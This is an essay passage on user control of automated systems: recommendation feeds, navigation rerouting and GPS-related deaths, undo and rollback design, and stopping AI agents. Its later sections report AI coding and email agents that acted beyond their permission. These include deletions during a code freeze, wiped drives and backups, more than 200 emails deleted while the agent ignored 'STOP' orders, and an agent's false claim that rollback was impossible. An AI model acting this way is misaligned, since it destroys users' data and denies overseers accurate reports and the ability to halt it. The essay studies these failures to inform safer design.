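Meta's old design is the clearest example here of what Girardin called dishonest automation, which is hard to leave because somebody profits when people stay. The option to switch off the recommendation feed was hard to find, people who used it lost convenient access to other features, and the feed switched back on by itself. Bits of Freedom says Meta did this for money, because a profiled feed can carry more advertising based on people's interests and behaviour.

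That explanation is plausible but unproven. The court judged what the design did to users and did not need to establish why Meta chose it. Superbloom's *Dark patterns in user controls*, a critique of YouTube's settings, points out that a company that earns money from engagement has an incentive to use deceptive designs, or at least not to invest in usable controls. Neglect may explain a weak button in an obscure menu, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the app discarded a choice it had already recorded.

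Many people, however, seem to like what recommendation systems give them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a large Netflix experiment in which better recommendations increased viewing time by 0.37 per cent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 per cent. These are small gains from improving a system that was already good. The paper also cites an estimate that returning to the main recommendation method of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people watch anything by 4 per cent.

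Viewing time, however, is poor evidence of what people want. Autoplay added 21 minutes a day to people's viewing without making the programmes any better. The increase in the number of different titles is more persuasive, because it suggests that people were finding things they would otherwise have missed. Participants in the smaller Netflix experiment generally felt in control of their time before it began. They were divided over whether autoplay's convenience was worth its drawbacks, but they had not been told the results.

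*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on information from the platforms, reports that on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. The rest may be content, they may never have found the controls, like the 44 per cent who had not heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button, or they may have tried one and seen no difference.

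Fabbri asks whether people will use the control that the DSA is meant to give them. Many may not, but that would not be a reason to make the choice to switch off expire. A lasting "off" setting does not affect people who enjoy their recommendations, because they can keep the default, and anyone who misses the personalised feed can switch it back on.

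## Noticing and refusing: navigation software

A navigation app cannot steer or brake, and a driver who dislikes its route can turn off at the next junction. Yet people have followed such apps into the sea and onto railway lines, and other drivers complain that the app keeps changing the route they chose. Axios' *Too much computer*, published shortly after the second 737 MAX crash, compared the aircraft with Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. Waze had sent the outlet's editor off a highway to avoid a traffic jam that did not exist.

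A driver who keeps turning down a detour has noticed the problem but cannot make the refusal last. Being free to turn the wheel does not help a driver who has not noticed the problem, which may be the case for someone heading for a collapsed bridge.

### What the app does when a driver refuses

When a driver leaves the suggested route, the app normally calculates a new one from the car's current position. Sometimes it tells the driver to turn back instead. In *No rerouting when I go the wrong way*, a post on Waze's user forum, Freddy describes setting off in the opposite direction to avoid a U-turn. He says Waze kept telling him to go the other way and never recalculated. Another user replied that this was not normal and that he could force a new route through the menu.

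An app may also change the route while the driver is following it, because traffic data suggest a quicker one. According to Waze's *View alternate routes*, the driver can then tap "Rerouting" to accept the change or "No thanks" to stay on the current route. The help page does not explain what happens if the driver taps neither, but users report that the app switches. In *Option to Disable Auto-Rerouting After Route Is Set*, a request on Waze's suggestion board, a driver points out that it isn't always possible or safe to watch the screen and tap "No thanks" in time. An unwanted change can also lead to a fine if the new route includes a road that requires a toll sticker. Another driver complains that during an eight-hour journey the app repeatedly switched, without asking, to a route that added almost an hour.

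Refusing a route change once may not prevent it from happening again. In *Stop Waze from changing my selected route*, a driver describes picking a road for pleasure, only for Waze to replace it with a faster one. He stopped, restored his route and set off, and Waze replaced it again. The app still selected routes to save time, so its next calculation produced the same result.

These complaints come from people annoyed enough to write, so they do not show how often the problem occurs. But they describe a control that stays available for only a very short time, and that the driver has to operate while doing something more important.

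#### What drivers can turn off

In March 2026, Google's help page for Google Maps on Android explained how to end navigation, choose an alternative route and avoid toll roads. A driver can also mute the voice, or limit it to alerts about traffic, construction and crashes. The page listed no setting that keeps the app on a chosen route. Muting may make a route change harder to notice, because the voice is one of the ways the app announces a better route.

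Waze lets drivers turn off personalised routes, which depend on their driving history, according to Waze's *Get personalized navigation*. This changes which routes the app prefers but does not lock the route. In Apple Maps, drivers can end a route by tapping "End Route" or asking Siri to stop navigating, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the current system. The guide's instructions for changing a route do not mention automatic rerouting. MacRumors' *iOS 26* explains that Apple Maps also learns a driver's usual routes and warns of delays on them, and that drivers can turn this feature off.

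All three apps therefore let a driver stop navigation completely. None of these help pages describes a way to keep the directions while refusing all changes to the route. MSPoweruser's *Google Maps Keeps Changing My Route* suggests working around this by adding stops along the way, so that any new route has to pass through them.

Some other products offer the missing control. Honda's *Traffic Rerouting* describes a built-in system with settings for automatic rerouting, rerouting with a notification, and no rerouting. TomTom's *Selecting a faster route* describes a device that shows a faster route in green as the driver approaches the turning. The driver accepts the new route by taking the turning and refuses it by driving on. This is better than a button with a time limit because the driver does not have to touch the screen.

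There is also a good argument against locking a route completely. iGeeksBlog's *I finally stopped Google Maps from changing my shared route* points out that nobody wants an app to keep directing drivers towards a barricade because the route was planned the day before. A lock should therefore block changes that only save time, but allow those that avoid a closed road.

### Why people follow bad directions

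The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people supervise machines badly. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also lose their skills without practice, although handling a breakdown may take more skill than normal running.

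Navigation software creates a milder version of this problem. A driver who follows spoken directions does not have to study a map, so may not know the main road would have been safer, or even which way the destination is.

Automation bias also makes it harder to notice and refuse a wrong instruction. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students flying a simple simulator. Some students had only gauges, which were always correct, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with only gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

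So the students did worse in these situations with a good aid than with none, although the evidence against it was in front of them. They were not trained pilots and nobody could get hurt, which may have made them less careful. Drivers also have far more evidence to check an aid against than a few gauges, at least in daylight.

Complacency is a related problem, in which people pay less attention to a machine because they expect it to work. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored a simulated engine. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Participants who only had to monitor the engine did not show the same complacency. Drivers, however, always have to divide their attention between checking the directions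 and driving.

Girardin complained in an essay for Near Future Laboratory that many engineers and data scientists who automate everyday tasks do not know these concepts, although research on them has helped prevent deadly errors in cockpits.

### When following is fatal

Nobody keeps an official count of accidents caused by following a navigation device. In *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) used news reports instead, a method borrowed from public health. They searched a database for English-language articles published since 2010 and found 408 relevant ones. After removing opinion columns and duplicate reports, they had 158 separate incidents, in which 52 people died.

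Ninety of the incidents were crashes. The vehicle became stranded or stuck in another 31, and the driver made a long detour in 25. A group of skiers set out for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived at Plagne, 715 kilometres away. Seven drivers went the wrong way along a road, and five incidents involved trespassing.

The researchers also recorded what had gone wrong with the technology, where an article gave enough detail.

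| Technological cause | Incidents | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect attributes | 64 | The map shows the road but lacks facts about it, such as its surface, width or headroom |
| Instructions or display | 18 | The directions are unclear or too simple for the junction |
| Route preference | 18 | The app picks or offers an unsuitable route, such as the shortest one |
| Wrong destination chosen | 8 | Two places have similar names |
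| Wrong coordinates | 7 | The app puts an address in the wrong place |
| Missing or incorrect map objects | 5 | The map is wrong about what exists |

The largest group mostly involves roads that exist but do not suit the vehicle. It includes 30 cases involving a road's physical characteristics and 17 involving headroom. Lorries were especially prone to such errors. Google's help page warns that its navigation is not intended for oversized vehicles, but a lorry driver may never read the warning.

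Unclear instructions can be just as dangerous. One driver was approaching a motorway entrance beside a railway line at night when his device told him to turn right. He turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed his car, but he had jumped out in time. Because satellite positions are imprecise, navigation software commonly moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on the map. Lin and colleagues suspect that this correction made this kind of mistake harder to notice, since a driver on the tracks may see the car shown on the road.

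Choice does not necessarily protect people either. A Canadian couple selected the "shortest" route across rural Nevada, which included a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The couple had a choice of routes, but the device did not show how this one differed.

Where the reports said whether the driver was local, 78 per cent of incidents involved drivers from outside the area. "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay," said one who had driven into a swamp. People use navigation more when they travel, so this share does not prove that unfamiliarity caused the incidents. Still, drivers who do not know the correct road plausibly have more trouble noticing that they have left it. Lin and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which navigation aids appeared to impair people's memory of their surroundings.

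Lin and colleagues found no incident caused by an app failing to adapt to a driver's intentional detour, although people often complain about such failures in studies of everyday use. Repeated directions back to the app's route seem to be mainly a nuisance, while the serious harm comes from directions that people accept.

The corpus cannot show how risky navigation software is. Journalists prefer to report fatal and bizarre accidents, 97 per cent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries, and some drivers may have died without leaving evidence that they were following navigation instructions. Navigation software also saves lives, such as by guiding people to emergency services. The comparison with ordinary crashes is still informative. In the corpus, 57 per cent of crashes involved only one vehicle, compared with 15 per cent in a sample of American crashes reported by the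 police.

#### The bridge in Hickory

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. It was dark and raining, and he was following a ten-minute route on Google Maps. The route crossed a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013, according to Mahoning Matters. His car fell 20 feet (6 metres) into a creek, and he drowned. Barricades normally closed the bridge, but they had been removed after vandals damaged them.

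Paxson could have refused the route by braking or steering away, but he apparently had no sign that he needed to. The Lin corpus contains only three cases in which the map missed a temporary blockage, but the blockage on Paxson's route had existed for nine years.

His family sued Google for negligence in September 2023 (Schoenbaum, 2023). The suit also names the owners of the private road, according to *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement by the family's lawyers, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky. Emails filed with the court show that another resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that it was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google confirmed that November that it was reviewing her report, and the family alleges that it then did nothing more (Schoenbaum, 2023). Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing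 the lawsuit. The published accounts date from the filing and record no ruling on whether Google was negligent.

The resident had noticed the danger and could avoid the bridge herself, but she needed Google to change the map to protect the next driver. She could not tell from the confirmation email whether Google had done so.

### How often drivers refuse

Drivers generally do not follow directions blindly. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, studied 17 people, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, who documented 65 trips with cameras and screen recordings. On 53 of the trips (82 per cent), the driver deviated at least once from the route the app had first recommended.

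The 82 per cent figure counts every trip with at least one turn that differed from the app's route, so it does not show what share of the instructions drivers rejected. The participants were volunteers found through personal contacts, and they knew a camera was recording them. Nearly half of the trips were commutes, on which people often left the app running without following it.

The drivers deviated because the app recommended roads that were unfamiliar or seemed unsuitable for driving, because it lacked local knowledge, or because its earlier directions had not matched their experience. They were more willing to accept a recommendation when a trip was urgent. In an earlier survey that Samson and Sumi cite, 49.1 per cent of people shown a prototype navigation screen chose the most fuel-efficient route home from work, and 18.4 per cent chose the fastest. An app built on the assumption that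 drivers choose roads only to save time will often misinterpret a refusal.

These results help explain why fatal cases occur even though people often refuse directions. People can easily reject directions on a commute because they know the roads and have an alternative in mind, but they have neither advantage on an unfamiliar road at night, when a mistake is most dangerous. A high overall rate of deviation is therefore weak evidence of safety.

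Drivers who work for a platform may lose money if they refuse the suggested route. An Uber passenger can complain about an inefficient route, and the company may reduce the fare. A driver who avoided a road for a good reason then has to justify the decision to someone who was not there. The complaint process does not show how often the fear of losing money keeps drivers on a bad route.

Companies can also learn from experienced drivers' deviations. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released data on 9,184 delivery routes and invited researchers to predict the order in which drivers made their stops. The organisers wanted to capture practical knowledge that the planning software lacked, such as where a van can park. Penalising every deviation would discourage drivers from supplying this knowledge.

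#### Whose interest the route serves

Drivers who refuse a suggested route can also affect other people. *How Does Driver Non-compliance Destroy Traffic Routing Control?* (2023) models a road network whose operator directs drivers around congestion. The share of drivers who comply varies randomly and may depend on the traffic. The paper calculates how much traffic can keep entering the network before it becomes unstable. Routing advice that would otherwise keep traffic moving can fail if too few drivers follow it.

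Google tested such routing by diverting a small share of Google Maps users in ten American cities, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). Average speeds on the congested roads rose by 2 per cent and travel times fell by 0.7 per cent, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour journey. Google Research says that people who were not using navigation also benefited.

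The benefit is real but small, and a driver might reasonably agree to take the detour to help. But a driver who assumes the app is offering the best route for them cannot properly decide whether to refuse one chosen partly for the benefit of others. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers.

### Holding the wheel and taking it back

Cars that steer themselves pose a different problem, because the driver has to take back control before refusing anything. Researchers usually study this in driving simulators. The car drives itself while the participant watches the road or does something else, until a signal prompts them to take over.

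Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019. The average time to take over was about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles an hour (113 km/h) covers about 85 metres. People took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal.

Some drivers respond much more slowly than the average. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. Even after taking over, drivers in an experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

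A driver using a navigation app should not face this delay, because both hands are already on the wheel. However, the participants in these experiments were given a signal to act, and Paxson was not. A navigation app cannot give such a signal if its data does not show that the bridge has gone. The driver has to notice the danger unprompted, and the simulator times do not include how long that takes. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS had a similar weakness.

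### What the design has to add

Lin and colleagues want navigation apps to warn drivers about particular dangers rather than give a general warning to watch the road, which does little good. Before a driver chooses the shortest route across a desert, for example, the app should warn that the route includes an unmaintained road. It should also account for the weather and the type of vehicle, so it does not send an ordinary car down a dirt track after heavy rain.

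Such warnings need data that are often missing. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies might leave a road out until they know at least its surface and headroom. This would prevent some accidents, but it could also remove the only road to a remote village from the map. A less drastic solution would be to keep the road and tell drivers that the app has no information about its condition, so that they have a reason to slow down.

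Reports from other people could prompt a similar warning. While Google was reviewing the message about the Hickory bridge, the app could have told approaching drivers that someone had reported that it had collapsed. Pranksters might submit false reports, which is a good reason not to close a road automatically on one person's word. A false warning would do much less harm if the route stayed the same, and drivers could slow down and look for themselves.

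Lin and colleagues propose that navigation software should ask the driver to look outside when the car may be in the wrong place. It would do this where a road runs beside a railway or another carriageway, if the measured position stays slightly off the expected line. A spoken question would be better than a message on the screen, because distraction was associated with more serious incidents. In five fatal cases, the driver had been using a non-essential feature, such as map zoom.

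Drivers who have already noticed and refused a route change mainly need their refusal to last. An app could let them choose "keep this route" once, and then suggest a change only if a road ahead closes or becomes dangerous. If the driver doesn't respond to a suggestion, the app should keep the current route when the change would only save four minutes, but switch routes and show the reason when a bridge ahead is closed. The app will sometimes be wrong about a closure, but an unnecessary detour usually adds only a few minutes.

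## Undo: reversing what a system has done

A driver whom an app has sent the wrong way can usually turn round and lose only a few minutes, but the actions software takes on files, accounts and bookings may be impossible to reverse unless somebody has prepared a way to do it. The program can store an inverse for each command, save a copy of the earlier state, delay an action so that people can cancel it, or follow an action with another that compensates for it.

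### Storing an inverse for each command

Most text editors and drawing programs keep a list of the user's commands, with the information needed to reverse each one. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, give the example of deleting the tenth character of a text. To reverse this, the program must have recorded the character when deleting it. When the user presses undo, the program runs the inverse of the last command.

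In 1984 Archer, Conway and Schneider described programs with undo using three lists, which Mancini, Dix and Levialdi illustrate in *Reflections on Undo*. The user history contains everything the user has done, including pressing undo. The active script contains the commands that produce the current document, and the pending script contains those the user has undone but can still redo. If someone types "hi", types "everybody" and presses undo, the history contains all three actions, the active script contains only "hi", and the pending script contains "everybody".

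Mancini and colleagues show that no realistic system can offer an ideal undo, one that always cancels whatever came before it, including another undo. Suppose one command takes a document from state *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s*<sub>a</sub>, and another takes it from *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s*<sub>b</sub>. Undo must return the document to *s*<sub>0</sub> from both states. If a second undo always cancels the first, then pressing undo in *s*<sub>0</sub> must lead to both *s*<sub>a</sub> and *s*<sub>b</sub>. This is possible only if the two states are identical, so the rule fails in any system with more than two states.

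Real programs avoid the contradiction by storing the history as well as the document. They differ in whether a second undo goes a step further back or reverses the first. In experiments, even experienced users of Microsoft Word had great difficulty predicting what undo would do in some situations.

Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, concluded that designers should treat undo as a user's intention to support rather than a command to implement. Someone who wants yesterday's plans back does not care whether the software restores them through an undo button, a backup or a new booking. By this standard, an undo button can work as specified and still not give users the result they wanted.

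### Undoing one step when others have followed

An older command is harder to reverse than the latest one, because later commands may depend on it. Prakash and Knister describe a circle with a radius of 6. A first command doubles the radius to 12, and a second sets it to 4. The inverse of the first command is to halve the radius, so if the user undoes only that command, the program halves 4 and produces a circle of radius 2, a size it never had.

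Undoing both commands restores the original radius of 6 only if the second is undone first. Undoing the second returns the radius to 12, and undoing the first then halves it to 6. In the opposite order, the radius becomes 2 and then 12.

The problem also arises when several people share a document. Dix's *Moving Between Contexts* gives an example in which Alison makes a change, Brian makes another, and Alison then presses undo. If the program reverses the latest change, it removes Brian's work, although Alison almost certainly wanted to reverse her own. Abowd and Dix found that reversing Alison's change has a clear meaning if the two changes commute, that is, if they give the same result in either order. The program can then treat her change as though it had come last.

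To undo an earlier change to text, a system often has to adjust for changes made since. Suppose Alison inserts an "x" as the fourth character of a word and Brian then inserts a "y" at the beginning. Her "x" is now the fifth character, so that is the one the system must delete to undo her change. Prakash and Knister built this adjustment into DistEdit, a toolkit for making group text editors. Their method also detects when a later change depends on an earlier one, in which case the user has to undo the later change first.

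AI agents also share work with people, and the design of some of their tools doesn't follow these lessons. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that lets agents record changes in Git, which many programmers use to keep a project's history. After the tool recorded one change and another contributor recorded a second, the researchers used a standard Git command to go back one step. The command removed the contributor's change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place.

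### Restoring a saved copy

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that somebody can restore later. Restoring it does not require a separate inverse for each command, which is useful when an agent can run almost any command.

The saved copy has to include everything that must stay consistent. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some coding agents restore a project's files but not the programs that were running at the time. Those programs keep running with data in memory from before the files were changed back. Restoring the programs but not the files causes the reverse problem, because the data in memory is then older than the files.

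Restoring even a complete saved copy can erase work that people have done since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit small text files, in some cases followed by a second writer, and then tried to remove the program's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests that had a second writer. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the program's version and the current version, removed only the program's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When the program and the second writer had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could decide. The tests used artificial files with one edit at a time, so they show that this loss can happen but not how often a merge would succeed in an office.

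Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent can put it back without needing anyone else's permission or help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A company that publishes a confidential file by mistake may meet the first two conditions, since it can take the file down within a minute. It fails the third if anyone has read the file.

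### Delaying the effect

After a user presses "Send", an email program with an "undo send" button waits some seconds before sending the message. Pressing the button during that time cancels the message, but it cannot recall one that has already gone out. A short delay is enough for someone who notices a missing attachment right away, but not for someone who discovers a mistake from the reply. A longer delay would let people catch more mistakes, but it would also hold up every message they did want to send.

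A system can also delay an action until a particular event instead of for a fixed time. *Cordon* (2026) describes a design in which an agent's local changes take effect but can be undone, while its external actions, such as emails, wait. When the agent has finished, the system checks the whole task and either releases the waiting actions or discards them. If a later step fails, an email written earlier is never sent. The disadvantage is that the agent cannot email someone a question and use the reply in the same task, because the email is not sent until the task is complete.

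### Compensating actions

Some actions have to take effect at once and have no exact inverse. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses this problem in databases. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a long transaction keeps shorter ones from using data they need.

A saga divides the long transaction into a series of short ones, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and other users can work between them. Each has a compensating transaction, *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on. If the fourth step fails, the system runs:

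*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, *T*<sub>3</sub>, *C*<sub>3</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

The database guarantees that either the whole saga finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. It does not guarantee a return to the earlier state, because other people may have acted on the intermediate results. For instance, a refund returns a customer's money but not the fee the bank charged when the payment emptied the account.

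### Moving a dinner

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to move a dinner from Thursday to Friday and book a different restaurant. The agent deletes the calendar entry, cancels the old booking, emails the guests and pays a deposit for the new table. The user then realises the agent moved the wrong dinner.

| Action | Invert | Delay | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the calendar entry | Yes, if the agent saved its details | Yes | Not needed |
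| Cancel the old booking | No, because the restaurant may give the table away | Yes, until the new table is certain | Perhaps, by booking again |
| Email the guests | No | Yes, until everything else has succeeded | Partly, with a correction |
| Pay the deposit | No, because the restaurant has the money | Briefly, at the risk of losing the new table | Yes, with a refund, perhaps minus a fee |

If a guest has already read the email and bought a non-refundable train ticket, none of these methods can restore the earlier situation.

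A rollback normally undoes the last step first, for the reason the circle example shows. But in this case the agent would start by undoing the deposit, and the user would lose the new table before anyone knew whether the old one was still free. The agent would then have to write to the guests without knowing where they were going to eat.

The agent could have avoided this by paying the refundable deposit first, then deleting the calendar entry, then cancelling the old booking, and sending the email last. It could then safely undo these steps in reverse order. It would discard the email if it had not been sent, book the old table again, restore the calendar entry, and only then give up the new table and ask for the deposit back. If the old table is no longer available, the agent should stop and ask the user, who still has the new table on Friday.

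If the email has already gone out, the agent can't correct it in reverse order, because it has to find out which table the guests will have before it can tell them. It could still ask them immediately not to make any arrangements yet.

### Three deletions

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, which held the company's live records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later message in which the agent admitted acting "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, and he would have lost the data if he had believed this. He tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

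PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026 when a coding agent sent a single deletion command to the company's hosting provider. The command took about nine seconds and also deleted the backups, because the provider stored them in the same volume as the database. News reports at the time said the company first had to use a copy about three months old, and that the provider later recovered the data from a separate backup of its own.

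In late 2025 a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a project's temporary files. The tool ran a deletion command on the user's whole D: drive. That command bypasses the Recycle Bin, which delays permanent deletion by keeping files until somebody empties it. Recovery software failed to restore the user's pictures and videos, so only copies kept elsewhere could replace them.

In each case, recovery depended on whether a copy existed that the agent's command had not reached. An emergency stop would have helped PocketOS little, because few people could notice a deletion and halt it within nine seconds. A hosting provider could protect its customers better by hiding a deleted database for some days before erasing it. It should also keep backups that cannot be deleted with the same credentials as the database.

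### Rollback systems for AI agents

Several research groups have built rollback systems for agents, and the most informative tests involve emails that should never be sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets reversible actions take effect immediately and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds back irreversible ones until the task is ready to complete. In the paper's example of a holiday booking, the agent makes real reservations for the flight, hotel and car, while the system holds back the confirmation email.

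The researchers ran workflows that ended in failures such as a timeout or a broken tool, and counted how many emails still went out in 500 attempts.

| Method | Emails that escaped |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the failure, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix, with the email correctly labelled | 0 |

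Compensation did badly because it starts only after the email has been sent. Restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's own state but cannot recall the message, and retrying may send it a second time. Two other methods that also held the email back let none through, but they needed more code for each tool. In a comparison where the task succeeded, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking every email.

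Atomix was not clearly better than checkpoints at recovering from ordinary faults. When each tool call in a simulated retail service had a 30 per cent chance of going wrong, agents completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) cleanly with Atomix, 16 of 30 (53 per cent) with checkpoints, and between 0 and 7 per cent with the other methods. Atomix also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If one email goes out and the next fails permanently, Atomix can only record which one went out.

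#### Who decides what is reversible

The 300 emails that escaped in the mislabelled test show how much depends on correct labels. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for an agent's actions: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They drafted labels for 536 agent tools. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57 per cent) irreversible.

These labels are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe and 6 were less severe. Some disagreements were about whether to count the possibility that an outsider had seen a change. Software companies labelling their own tools will probably differ more, since even the scheme's creators could not apply it consistently.

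A system therefore needs a cautious rule for tools it does not recognise. Waghmare and Sufi treat them as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that instead assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. In the dinner example, if a developer forgot to specify a correction for the email, the rollback would skip the email and the guests would still go to the wrong restaurant.

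The companies that run online services are better placed to know what they can reverse. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each service provide an "undo" call for each action and state its limits, such as a deadline or a non-refundable payment. If a task uses several services, the earliest deadline applies to the whole task. For example, if an agent books a hotel that can be cancelled within 24 hours and a restaurant that can be cancelled within two, it would have to tell the user that the whole plan can be undone for only two hours. This is only a proposal, and it depends on companies doing extra work to help customers cancel.

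Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an agent with good undo could ask for permission less often. In records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, their policy would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Saving a copy before eligible file changes would have reduced this only to 1,903, partly because very few actions in these runs changed private files. Agents that spend all day editing documents might benefit more, but they would still have reason to ask before making a payment or sending an email.

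#### An agent's backtracking and a user's undo

Some rollback systems are mainly for the agent. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes one that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it decides that an attempt has gone wrong, restoring both its working context and its controlled environment. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewing model that periodically checks the agent's progress and can order a rollback even if the agent has not requested one. The system then chooses the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem, keeping lessons from the failed attempt but discarding claims that are no longer true. On three sets of long tasks, it raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

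Backtracking is useful, but it is not an escape control, because no person decides to use it. It helps an agent that has failed at the task as it understands it, but an agent that has moved the wrong dinner because it misunderstood the request has no reason to backtrack.

The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has an undo command that reverses the agent's latest file operation by deleting a file it created or restoring one it changed or deleted. The log behind this command does not cover files changed indirectly, for example when the agent installs a software package, so the system also keeps a separate hidden history of the project. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user reverse changes to an agent's long-term memory by asking in ordinary language, but this does not reverse what the agent has done in outside services. A user who asks such an agent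 to "forget the dinner change" might reasonably expect it to restore the original restaurant booking too.

*Planarian* (2026) offers the same snapshots and rollbacks to users and agents, covering local files, running programs and affected remote services. Sharing the mechanism is sensible, but users also need an undo that works after the agent has finished and without the agent's agreement. The Replit founder also needed an independent way to see which copies existed, because the agent's account of them was wrong.

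### Does easy undo make people careless?

Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, argue that undo can cause some of the losses it is supposed to prevent. People who trust it take more risks, and some of their mistakes will happen in situations where it doesn't work. Their example is Microsoft Word 5.1, in which undo usually worked but became unavailable if the user switched to the outline view. Someone who deleted a passage casually and then changed the view could lose text that a more careful person would have kept.

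The argument is right about individual mistakes, but people would have to become much more careless to end up worse off overall. Suppose someone without undo makes ten serious mistakes a year, all of them permanent. With undo that works 99 per cent of the time, they would have to make 1,000 such mistakes a year to suffer ten permanent losses. If it works only 80 per cent of the time, they would have to make 50. Dix and colleagues do not claim that undo that works 99 per cent of the time is worse than none, and they offer scenarios, not measurements of how people's behaviour changes.

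Taking more risks can also be a benefit, as Shneiderman assumes in his rule on easy reversal. Prakash and Knister similarly suggest that people contribute more freely to a shared document when they know others can undo their changes without losing anyone else's work.

The objection is more serious for AI agents because their failures to undo are concentrated in actions that affect other people. A user may see an agent restore files perfectly for months and stop checking its work, then find that it can't take back an email or a payment. The agent's average success rate would still look excellent. An agent should therefore tell the user before an action whether undo will work and for how long, and should keep approval prompts for actions it cannot reverse.

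Undo also needs safeguards, because people can lose work by using it accidentally. Word 6 let people undo up to 100 commands and then redo them, but typing anything after an undo permanently removed the option to redo. Dix and colleagues imagine a user who accidentally undoes everything back to a blank page, then touches the space bar while reaching for the redo button. They suggest asking for confirmation after a large undo. For an agent, saving the current state before every rollback would be safer, because a user who restored the wrong checkpoint could then return to the saved state.

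## Stopping AI agents

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked at Meta on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), asked an AI agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting messages anyway. She typed several orders to stop on her phone, but the agent kept deleting until she ran to the computer running it and ended the process there. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, and Wang and colleagues say the deletions were irreversible.

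The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and files and takes instructions through messaging apps. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's own account, with a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, and a comment in one of them described looping until everything old was gone.

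### Why typing "stop" did not work

Yue had relied on two safeguards that were only text for the model to read. Her instruction to wait for approval had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was too big for the model to handle in one go, so OpenClaw compacted the conversation, replacing its earlier parts with a shorter summary. Yue concluded that her instruction had been lost when this happened. Evidently nothing else in her set-up prevented a deletion without permission.

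Her orders to stop were also text. According to the early-2026 manual, a copy of which survives in openskynet, a project built from OpenClaw's code, messages that arrived during a run waited by default until the run ended and then went to the model together. If Yue had left this setting alone, the model would have received "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it had finished deleting. With a different setting, it might have received the order sooner, but the order would still have worked only if the model acted on it, which is also a weakness of the Escape key.

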